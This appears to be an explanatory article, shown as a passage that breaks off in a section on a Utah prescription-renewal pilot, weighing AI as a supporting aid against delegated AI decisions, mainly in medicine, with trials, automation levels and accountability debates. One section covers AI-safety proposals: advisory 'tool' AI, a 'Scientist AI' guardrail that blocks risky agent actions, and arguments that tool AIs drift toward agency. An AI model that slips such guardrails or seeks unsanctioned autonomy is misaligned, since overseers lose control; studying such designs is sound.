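# Keeping AI in a supporting role: human-AI teams, responsibility and the place of empathy

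## What it means to keep AI in a supporting role

When AI has a supporting role, it informs, drafts, checks or sorts, while a person owns the task and makes the decision. Advocates see this as a safe way to use AI in fields such as medicine, law and warfare, where mistakes do serious harm. Critics reply that some tasks should be left entirely to AI, since involving a person can slow the work down or make it worse. Psychologists and engineers were already arguing over how to divide work between people and machines in the middle of the twentieth century, before modern AI.

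A radiologist reads a scan to find out whether a patient is bleeding internally. Detection software has already marked one region as a probable bleed. The radiologist looks at that region, weighs it against the rest of the scan and the patient's history, and writes the report. Whether or not the mark changes the radiologist's mind, the diagnosis belongs to the radiologist, who will have to answer for it if it is wrong. A radiologist who uses such software described the relationship similarly in an interview reported in *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026): "We make the final call."

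AI is in a supporting role only if a person has the final say, meaning the authority to accept, change or reject what the AI offers. Delegation means giving the AI a whole task, or a whole class of cases, to complete without a person deciding each one. A hospital would be delegating, for example, if it let software clear every scan the software rated as normal without a radiologist opening the file. The same hospital could use the software only for advice on the remaining scans, so whether AI is in a supporting role has to be judged for each task rather than for the hospital as a whole.

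A person with the final say can still misuse AI advice, either by following it when it is wrong (overreliance) or by rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). To help avoid these errors, the radiologist in the interviews wanted a warning when the software might perform poorly on a scan, for instance because of the thickness of the image slices or because the patient's data did not resemble the training data.

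### Five kinds of support

"Supporting" covers several arrangements that feel quite different to the person doing the work.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the person does | Who acts last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Gives its own answer to the question at hand | Compares that answer with their own judgment and decides | The person |
| First draft | Produces a full version of a letter, report or plan | Corrects it and approves it | The person |
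| Safety check | Goes over finished work and flags possible errors | Does the work first, then reconsiders whatever the AI flagged | The person, provided the AI can only warn |
| Sorting | Ranks cases or assigns them to queues | Decides the cases, in the order the AI has set | The person, for every case they open |
| Paperwork | Transcribes, summarises and fills in forms | Makes the decision without AI and checks the record | The person |

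A second opinion can come before or after the person has formed a view. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes experiments of both kinds. In one, participants estimated the price of a house, then saw the AI's estimate and adjusted it to reach a final figure. In another, participants saw the AI's label before naming the object or dog breed in a picture, so this design, unlike the first, leaves no record of what they thought unaided.

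Paperwork is the least contested of the five because the AI has no part in the decision. In workshops run by Woodruff and colleagues (cited by Lee and colleagues), 54 knowledge workers from seven industries often expected generative AI to take over menial work, with humans reviewing it, but they also worried about losing skills.

Safety checks and sorting can more easily exceed a supporting role. A safety check stays within it only while the person remains free to ignore the warning. *Human-AI Team Interaction* (2022), part of a report on human-AI teams by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, describes a system in US fighter aircraft that takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent. In those seconds the system, not the pilot, acts last, and for good reason. With sorting, the loss of human control can be harder to notice. If a clinic's software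 puts patients into urgent and non-urgent queues and the staff never reach the end of the non-urgent one, the software has in effect decided those cases, perhaps without anyone meaning to delegate them.

### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues considered which jobs should go to people in a new air traffic control system the United States was planning. They sketched four possible systems. One was fully automatic, and another was automatic with people watching over it. In a third, machines did most of the work and people handled a few critical functions. In the last, people stayed in control and machines had what amounts to a supporting role, gathering, transmitting and displaying the data people needed.

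To help choose, the group drew up what engineers now call the Fitts list. The group judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a long memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding fast and with great force, doing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. Many later readers turned the list into a rule that each function should go to whichever side does it better, but the group had warned that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do. That warning was wise, since software that finds a bleed on a scan does the kind of pattern perception that the list gave to people.

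Two other remarks in the report have held up better than the list. People who only watch a machine get bored and stop paying attention, so Fitts and his colleagues proposed that machines should monitor people instead. For example, a machine should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. This is an early form of the strict safety check, which blocks an error rather than just flagging it. They also foresaw deskilling, in which people who regularly work with a machine lose some of their ability to work without it. A pilot who relies on the autopilot, for instance, may lose some skill at flying by hand.

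The Fitts list treats each function as a job for one side or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, needed something finer, because the operator of a remote-controlled underwater vehicle and the computer on board share the same job. They laid out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without reference to anyone. In the condensed wording that later writers use, the levels in between run as follows:

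- At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests a single one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and then acts.
- At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the person learns of it always, on request, or only when the computer's own rules call for a report.

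The supporting role covers levels 2 to 5. At level 6, the machine goes ahead unless the person stops it. A busy or distracted supervisor will therefore let through cases that no person has decided, which is delegation by the definition above.

A single number still fails to describe most real systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions that designers can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. The radiologist's software does much of the analysis, makes one suggestion at the decision stage, and leaves the report to the radiologist. Paperwork tools do nearly the reverse, since people use them after the decision. The split also shows why sorting is hard to classify. Ranking patients by risk looks like analysis, but it is also a decision for the patient at the bottom of the queue, because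 it determines who waits.

Some researchers reject such scales altogether. According to the National Academies, critics say that the scales lack a scientific basis, fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders answer that a word like "semi-autonomous" means very little until someone specifies who does what, and that the scales allow the level to change during the work. The defenders seem right that the vocabulary is useful, but it matters who changes the level. The person sets it in adaptable automation, while the system sets it in adaptive automation, so a person may have the final say at one moment and lose it at the next without having chosen to.

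### Refuse, assist or replace

The philosopher Melvin Chen distinguishes three positions on whether and how medicine should adopt AI. The Neo-Luddite option is to resist all medical AI and, where possible, remove technology already in use. The Assistive option is to use AI to help doctors and nurses without replacing them. The Substitutive option is to adopt AI with the aim of eventually replacing them completely. Chen favours the Assistive option.

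The map is useful, but it leaves a wide gap between assisting and replacing. A hospital that lets software clear normal scans alone has gone beyond the Assistive option for those scans, but it may still want to keep its radiologists. Much of the current disagreement is about which tasks, if any, AI should complete alone. Few people want to ban medical AI or replace all hospital staff with it.

### How common the arrangement is, and how it shades into others

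In laboratory experiments on human-AI teams, the most common arrangement is for a human to make the final decision. Hughes and Habli collected 54 such experiments, published up to April 2025, and grouped them by how the members depended on each other, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led and how they communicated. The largest group, called "AI Assistant", had 18 experiments, about a third of the total. In these, one AI contributes first, and then one human makes the final decision, which only the human is allowed to make. The next largest group had 11 experiments with teams of three or more, such as a human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator on a simulated reconnaissance flight. Across all 54 experiments, the AI advised others in 32 and managed others in two, while humans advised in four and managed in 20.

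These figures describe what researchers choose to study. Many of the experiments used video games, and the search included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so the count provides little evidence of how hospitals or banks divide their work. Hughes and Habli also warn that findings from one type of team are unlikely to apply to another. An experiment in which a person and an AI play car football side by side is poor evidence about a radiologist who receives advice from an AI, even though researchers call both "human-AI teams".

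Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 workers in the United States who used AI systems at work, and found that the AI played three roles. For the six doctors, it was an assistant. For the five bank employees, it was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and the employees had to explain the result to customers, often without knowing the reasons. For the five workers in the management group, which ranged from restaurant crew to a recruiting director, it was a manager whose output set what people were expected to do. The researchers call it accountability-authority asymmetry when a worker must answer for an outcome that the system has partly or wholly decided. A bank customer, for example, sees a person across the desk and may well assume that this person made the decision.

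The recruiting director's case is the most instructive of these because the AI has a supporting role on paper. The system only recommends, which puts it at level 4 on the scale of automation, the same level as the radiologist's software. But the director's team usually followed the recommendation, and anyone who disagreed had to justify it to the others. "Choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending," the director said. For the doctors, questioning and overriding the software was an ordinary part of the job. Whether a person really decides therefore depends on the habits of the workplace as well as the design of the software. The study is small, and each role appeared in only one sector, so it cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of working in a hospital or a bank. But it convincingly shows that people can feel free to reject an AI's advice in one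 workplace and pressured to follow the same kind of advice in another.

Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, calls the two sides of this line "Centaur" and "Minotaur" arrangements. In a Centaur, the human frames the problem, directs the work and keeps the final authority. In a Minotaur, AI drives the work, and the humans supervise, handle exceptions or lend it legitimacy. One of Jadad's Minotaur examples is a hospital where AI triage sets the default order of patients and clinicians have limited power to override it. An organisation can drift from Centaur to Minotaur as the system gets more capable and people challenge it less, while the job titles and signatures stay the same. Jadad's framework is conceptual and doesn't include measurements of how often such drift occurs, but the recruiting director's account fits it closely.

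### Augmentation and synergy

Who makes a decision is a separate question from how good the decision is. Augmentation means that the human with AI performs better than the human alone. Synergy means that the human with AI performs better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022) notes that people who plan human-AI teams generally assume that humans and AI will perform better together than either would alone. The report argues that this is unlikely to happen automatically, and that the people in the team must be able to understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions using its output, and control it in time.

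A human-AI team can achieve augmentation without synergy. In a hypothetical hospital, a doctor alone correctly diagnoses 70 patients in 100, the software alone 80, and the doctor with the software 75. The doctor has good reason to welcome the software, but five more patients in every hundred get a wrong diagnosis than if the software had worked alone.

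## The case for keeping AI in a supporting role

When software alone diagnoses more accurately than a doctor who uses it, leaving the doctor in charge means more patients are misdiagnosed. Supporters of leaving the doctor in charge must either explain what patients get in return or deny that the software is that good. Some point to things that AI cannot do. Others accept that AI may diagnose better than doctors, but argue that a decision about a patient's life needs a person who will answer for it. Researchers who worry about advanced AI in general add that a system that only gives advice can do damage in fewer ways than one that acts. Hospitals often have a more practical reason. They can bring in an AI assistant now, and trials have begun to measure what they gain from it.

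### Chen's two deficits

Chen argues that AI should assist doctors rather than replace them because medical AI has two "formal deficits". A formal deficit exists when human professionals at their best outperform the most advanced AI at its best, and there is no near prospect of closing the gap by making the human skill computable.

The causality deficit concerns diagnosis, in which a doctor reasons backwards from symptoms to their cause. In 2019, Chen argued that programs such as Stanford's MYCIN and IBM's Watson relied on correlation and had no model of cause and effect. Such a program might find that people who carry lighters often get lung cancer but be unable to work out that smoking explains both. Children, by contrast, draw causal inferences from an early age. Chen thought it premature to count on engineers closing this gap with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models, which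 combine diagrams of causes and effects with equations for how each effect depends on its causes. Figures from the time supported Chen's argument. In one comparison that Chen cites, doctors got 72.1% of diagnoses right and symptom-checking programs got 34.0%.

The care deficit concerns everything a good doctor does besides finding the right answer. A doctor with bad news can soften their tone, keep eye contact, give the patient time to absorb it and reach out a hand. Chen thinks people can do this because they live among others and know what it is to be mortal. Software without a body cannot touch anyone, and nurses in one case rejected an AI system because it kept them from hands-on care. Robots have bodies, but they may provide care without caring about the patient. Chen concedes, however, that many paid carers don't care about their patients either, and that a patient who knowingly plays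 along with a robot's affection is not deceived.

This argument depends heavily on how Chen defines a deficit. Chen compares the best AI with the best professionals, and so can set aside careless doctors and indifferent nurses as people performing below their potential. But patients see whoever is on duty. Chen admits in a note that without this standard, replacement looks more attractive in places where the best AI beats the average professional. For a short-staffed clinic at night, the comparison with the average professional is surely the one that matters.

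The causality deficit has not lasted. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. They scored 74% with their usual resources and 76% with access to GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Someone had already gathered the facts for these cases, whereas a doctor at the bedside has to draw them out of a worried patient. Still, GPT-4 appeared in 2023, only four years after Chen saw no prospect of parity, and much stronger models have since replaced it. These models may still not understand causes, and that may affect how they fail on unusual patients, but Chen's definition depends on how well AI performs.

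The care deficit is harder to judge, since it depends on what patients need from a carer and how they respond when a machine is used to provide it. Chen also makes two arguments that don't depend on any deficit. Ageing populations will want more care than health services have the staff to give, and AI can make up for human limits, such as by reminding a tired doctor of a disease they hadn't considered. These are good reasons to use AI in medicine but not to limit it to assistance, because a shortage of doctors is also a reason to let software finish some tasks without them.

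### From what AI cannot do to what it cannot answer for

In a more recent commentary, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School concede the point that Chen lost, that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and patient records. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Parsons and Rodman see the doctor's lasting role as choosing tests, treatments and follow-up that suit a particular patient after the diagnosis.

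A blood thinner would lower the risk of a stroke for an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who often falls, but it would raise the risk of a serious bleed after a fall. Software may well estimate both risks better than any doctor, but the decision also depends on what the patient fears most. One patient dreads the disability that a stroke can bring, while another has nursed a spouse through a brain haemorrhage and dreads that more. Parsons and Rodman point out that guidelines can't settle the decision either, because guidelines lean towards the kinds of people who took part in trials, and real patients often have several diseases at once, difficult circumstances, or goals that the trials did not measure. Good doctors therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, "and someone must answer for that deviation." Parsons and Rodman see the clinician's enduring role as accountability,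 which means owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the result.

Professional bodies have publicly taken a similar position. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised AI second opinions as "much better informed than any doctor in the country." Six physician organisations replied the next day in the *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (American College of Physicians, 2026). They complained that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust" (quoted in Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). The groups welcomed AI as a source of tools and insights, but they described physicians as people who ask questions, judge each patient in context and take responsibility for the care they give.

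The American College of Physicians had already taken a firmer position in a paper that summer. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the College treats AI as "augmented" intelligence, not as a substitute for a physician's judgment. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the College would allow autonomous AI only rarely, for simple, low-risk decisions, and only if a clinician can always step in. All these groups represent people whose livelihoods depend on the answer. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to judge their argument on its merits rather than by how many people signed it.

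If the case for keeping AI in a supporting role rests on accountability, higher test scores from a new model can't refute it. But a wrong diagnosis does the same damage whether or not anyone answers for it. Supporters who grant that AI is more accurate therefore have to argue that accountability is worth some lost accuracy, or that it improves decisions in ways accuracy scores don't measure.

### Deciding and answering

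People often answer for things they did not decide. The head of a hospital laboratory answers for thousands of blood results that a machine produced and nobody checked individually. A hospital could similarly let software choose the dose of a blood thinner and name a senior doctor who must explain any failures and switch the software off if it goes wrong. That doctor would be answerable even though no clinician had decided the individual case.

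Parsons and Rodman reply that clinicians truly own a decision only if they have thought it through themselves and have something to lose if it turns out badly. This is a convincing criticism of people who sign whatever recommendation appears on the screen. But the head of the laboratory does reason about whether the machine is accurate enough, how to monitor it and when to stop using it. That reasoning is enough for a blood test because the test has a correct answer, and the laboratory can count how often the machine gets it wrong. The right choice between risking a stroke and risking a bleed depends on what the patient wants, so nobody can compute an error rate for it, and someone has to weigh it in each case.

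The need to weigh a patient's values is therefore a strong argument for human involvement in choices between risks, but a much weaker one in detection. Whether a scan shows a bleed doesn't depend on the patient's values, though there may be other good reasons for a radiologist to read it.

Parsons and Rodman also believe that having a stake changes how people decide. A clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and one who expects to see the patient again considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly. That seems right, but having a stake does not always improve decisions. Doctors who fear blame sometimes order tests that protect the doctor more than the patient.

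The two physicians stress that the patient lives with the consequences, so the patient has the best claim to decide which risks to run. The doctor's part is to help with that choice and then stand by it. The physicians give good grounds for keeping a person in charge of such decisions, but they need to explain more fully why a doctor should lead the conversation once an AI can explain the risks just as clearly. The most promising answer is probably that the doctor has a stake in the outcome, since patients may reasonably want advice from someone who also has something to lose.

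### Advisers that cannot act

Accountability deals with mistakes AI makes while doing the job people gave it. Some researchers have a different worry, that a very capable system could pursue a goal nobody intended and act in the world to reach it. They see keeping AI in an advisory role as a way to limit what it can do.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both can work out which action would best serve some purpose, but an agent carries the action out, while a tool only shows the result to a person. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it calculates a good route and displays it, and the driver can ask for another route or ignore it. Karnofsky thought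 that people could build very powerful AI this way and avoid many of the dangers the institute had described.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues develop the idea into a design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without having aims in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. Someone who asked whether a new drug damages the liver would get a probability that takes competing explanations into account, rather than the answer most likely to please them. Researchers could use such a system to speed up their work. The paper also proposes it as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and allow the action only if the estimate was low enough. In that second use the system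 blocks as well as advises, like the aircraft software that takes the controls before a crash, so it goes beyond a strictly supporting role.

The standard reply is that AI advisers will become agents. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that a firm whose software needs a person to approve each step will lose business to one whose software doesn't. It also argues that a system will learn more if it can run experiments, look things up and choose which calculations to make. Even a hospital that wants only advice therefore has a reason to prefer an agent, because a diagnostic system that can order its own tests will probably give better advice.

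Events since then have largely favoured Branwen's view. Programmers who used to accept or reject single lines from a coding assistant now hand over whole tasks. Advisory AI may still be as safe as its supporters believe, but this shift shows that safety alone won't stop people from giving AI more autonomy. Bengio and colleagues seem to accept this, since their proposed guardrail against agents is useful only if somebody builds agents.

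Whether an AI has a supporting role depends on the powers it is given. A model that can act as an agent still has a supporting role in a clinic that doesn't let it order tests or prescribe, while a model built only to answer questions loses that role if a hospital connects its answers directly to the pharmacy. Rules about who may prescribe can therefore limit the pressure that Branwen describes, at least in medicine, whatever kind of AI the industry builds. The safety argument also matters much more for powerful general systems than for a program that marks possible bleeds on scans, which could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

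### Errors caught before they do harm

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried out a safety check called AI Consult. The software runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. At key points, it compares what the clinician has written with what would be expected and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, yellow an optional suggestion, and red a problem the clinician must look at before going on. The clinician can still overrule the software.

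Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits across 15 of the clinics, comparing clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimate that, across all of Penda's visits, the tool would avert diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

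This is close to an ideal supporting role, but the researchers stress that the gain also depended on fitting the tool into the clinicians' routine and actively encouraging them to use it. OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, was also a partner in the study. Clinicians made fewer errors on paper, but the study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards.

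During a colonoscopy, software can highlight possible growths on the video while the doctor is still moving the camera. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the gain in the first trial came from small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later got cancer.

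The best large-scale evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the full results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

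Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading without AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers that were found at screening or afterwards, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so women without cancer were equally likely to get the all-clear.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of the last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 per 1,000, about one woman in 5,000. The researchers set out to rule out a rate more than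 20% higher with AI and narrowly succeeded, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure and suggests, but does not prove, that it is better. As Sánchez notes, the trial's analyses did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

Supporters often cite the trial as a success for AI as an assistant, and it mostly is, since at least one radiologist read every examination. But the AI's score also determined how many radiologists read each one, and for most women it removed the second reader. This sorting gave the software a decision that a person used to make by default. Because the trial introduced the score, the marks and the sorting together, it cannot show which of them produced the gain.

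Other studies have divided the work differently. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes one from Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. With AI support, the radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it, and did not recall significantly more women for further tests. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists without it. AI alone found 98% as many as the two radiologists, which was within the study's margin for calling it no worse. This last result weakens the case for keeping AI in a supporting role, because it means the remaining radiologist added little, at least to detection.

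### Time freed

The Swedish trial also shows how much work an AI assistant can save. Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 compared with 109,692). The saving came from dropping second readings, so it depended on the AI's sorting and not on its marks. A hospital that used the AI only as a second opinion and kept both radiologists would not get this saving.

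Saving time on paperwork is less risky. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two commercial scribes or work as usual. Compared with usual practice, Nabla cut the time spent on each note by 9.5%, or about half a minute on a five-minute note, while Microsoft's DAX made no significant difference. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which must have diluted the effect. They also reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

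AI scribes may affect how doctors feel more than how long their work takes. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Afshar and colleagues gave 66 clinicians a scribe in stages, in random order. The clinicians reported clearly less exhaustion and detachment from their work once they had it. Their sense of professional fulfilment also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. However, they knew they were using the scribe, and people who have hoped for relief from paperwork may be inclined to report it.

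Employers decide how the saved time is used. The American College of Physicians wants doctors to spend it on more quality time with patients, according to epocrates, but a manager could just as easily book more appointments. That may be the right choice where people wait months to see a doctor, but then doctors don't get the extra time to listen that AI was promised to give them.

### Starting small, with existing licences and insurance

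A hospital can adopt an AI assistant one task at a time, starting with notes and moving on to second opinions if the notes go well. If a tool disappoints, the staff can switch it off because they still know how to do the work. Doctors seem to be adopting AI this way. Littrell reports that 81% of the nearly 1,700 physicians in an American Medical Association survey used AI professionally in 2026, more than double the share in 2023. But the average physician used it for only 2.3 purposes, up from 1.1, according to Healthcare News.

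The arrangement also fits the current licensing system. States license people to practise medicine, and a doctor who takes advice from software is still a licensed doctor. The profession wants to keep licences limited to people. The answer given in the American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, from November 2026, is "Not AI". A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) earlier that year called for model laws to keep AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care, and to stop the federation of state medical boards from opening the way to licences for AI "providers". Fitting the current system is an advantage for anyone who wants to use AI soon, but it is a weak argument about how things should be in ten years, since lawmakers can change licensing laws.

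Malpractice insurance supports this case less clearly. In an interview that Littrell quotes, Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said that a doctor who follows AI advice that departs from the accepted standard of care, and whose patient is harmed, has by definition violated that standard. If the patient does well, nobody sues, so the doctor gets no legal benefit from having followed the advice. Doctors therefore have most reason to follow the AI when it agrees with them, which is when it adds least. Anderson expects this to slow adoption, but also thinks that AI will eventually become the standard of care. Felipe Millon, an OpenAI executive, told the Washington summit that the standard had already changed and that failing to get a second opinion from AI is malpractice today. If courts come to agree, liability rules will push doctors to consult AI but still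 leave the decision to them.

### What patients ask for

Patients have mostly asked for AI in a supporting role. For *Community perspectives on health AI*, Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues (2026) held five online deliberations in Michigan in 2024 with 159 members of the public. Each lasted five and a half hours and included talks by experts, which gave participants more information than a telephone survey would. Participants hoped that AI would speed up diagnosis, detect conditions that doctors often miss, shorten waiting times and reduce paperwork. They also wanted to know when AI was used in their care and how it reached its results. Most of these hopes are for an assistant, and earlier research that Ryan and colleagues cite found that patients prefer clinicians to make the decisions.

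People with a serious illness have expressed the same wish more directly. Alves, Alhussein and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, ran workshops with 24 participants, including 11 people with Parkinson's disease and six health professionals. Participants considered human review of AI output essential. Clinicians elsewhere tend to agree. Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, combined 13 interview and discussion studies with 238 clinicians in six countries. Several clinicians saw AI as an assistant that could take over particular burdens. Some feared that it would weaken the human connection with patients, while others thought it might leave them more room for empathy.

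None of this measures how many people would refuse care from AI alone. The Parkinson's workshops recruited participants through personal and professional networks and required them to have a basic understanding of AI, and nearly half of the Michigan participants worked in health care. More importantly, participants didn't have to give anything up to keep a human in charge. Someone who says in a workshop that a doctor should always decide might choose differently if the doctor had no appointment for three months and the AI could help that evening.

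## The case for giving AI tasks of its own

Supporters of delegation think that where AI does a task more accurately than people, requiring a person to decide every case makes care less accurate, more expensive and harder to get. For example, if a patient could see an AI this evening or a doctor in three months, a rule that only doctors may decide leaves the patient without help for three months. Other critics of the supporting role want people to stay involved but think AI should be a teammate rather than an assistant, able to raise a concern without being asked, question the human and hand work back.

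### Delegation by measured performance

The argument for delegation has four premises:

1. On some tasks, AI working alone makes fewer harmful mistakes than the people who would otherwise do the work, and fewer than those people make with AI advice.
2. Having a person decide each case costs money and time, and some patients go without care as a result.
3. Whatever else the person contributes, such as answering for the decision, is either available in another way or not worth the extra mistakes and delays.
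4. Hospitals and regulators should choose the arrangement under which patients fare best.

On this argument, AI should complete those tasks without a person deciding each case. People would still choose the tasks, track the error rate and stop the system if the rate rose.

The comparison with people who have AI advice is essential to the first premise. If software beats only unaided doctors, that may just mean doctors should use it. Parsons and Rodman reject the third premise because they think a clinician who answers for a decision must also have reasoned it through.

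The case for delegating to AI needs less evidence where no doctor is available. The alternative there may be a relative's advice or nothing, so software that is worse than a good doctor could still leave patients better off. This reasoning doesn't apply to a well-staffed hospital, where delegation would still need the full argument.

### What MAI-DxO did

The best evidence for the first premise comes from MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft tested in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials such as books and websites. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83%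 on Complex Case Benchmark* adds that physicians without reference materials scored 22% on the hard cases. The materials helped a good deal but closed less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO.

Many earlier tests gave the AI a finished summary of the case. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe a more demanding design in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 published cases into simulations that open with a few sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis.

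A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a question or test that would have produced it. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model, the Judge, grades the diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. Physicians who rechecked a sample of the grades mostly agreed with them, and where they disagreed, the Judge had usually been too strict.

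MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an ordinary language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, the underlying model treated an antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

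The study is also relevant to the second premise. In the 2025 version, running the model cost about 15 cents a case. If a physician also has to work through every case, the physician's time accounts for nearly all the cost of reaching a diagnosis, excluding tests.

But simulated cases leave out a lot. Every patient in the *New England Journal* cases was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. This is a serious gap because a system that is quick to suspect rare diseases will do well on a set of cases full of them. The Gatekeeper also gives clear answers, whereas real patients forget things, misunderstand questions or hide what embarrasses them. And the simulation stops at the diagnosis, so it cannot show whether anyone would have recovered sooner.

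The comparison also put the physicians at a disadvantage. In the 2025 version, they worked through a text chat, without seeing the patient or consulting a colleague, and many would normally have referred such cases to a specialist. The *Science* study, too, compared the system with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists. The 33-point lead on emergency cases is harder to dismiss because those cases are closer to everyday hospital work. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments of the same patients.

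Even a clear win in Boston would not fully settle the first premise, because none of these comparisons includes physicians who have MAI-DxO's advice.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic try out an AI that handles a much simpler task, renewing prescriptions. State and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it will not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

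Doctronic's pilot in Utah aims to keep people from running out of medicine they already take. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that 125,000 preventable deaths occur each year in the United States because people don't take their medication. He attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Some of that difficulty is cost, which a faster renewal does not remove.

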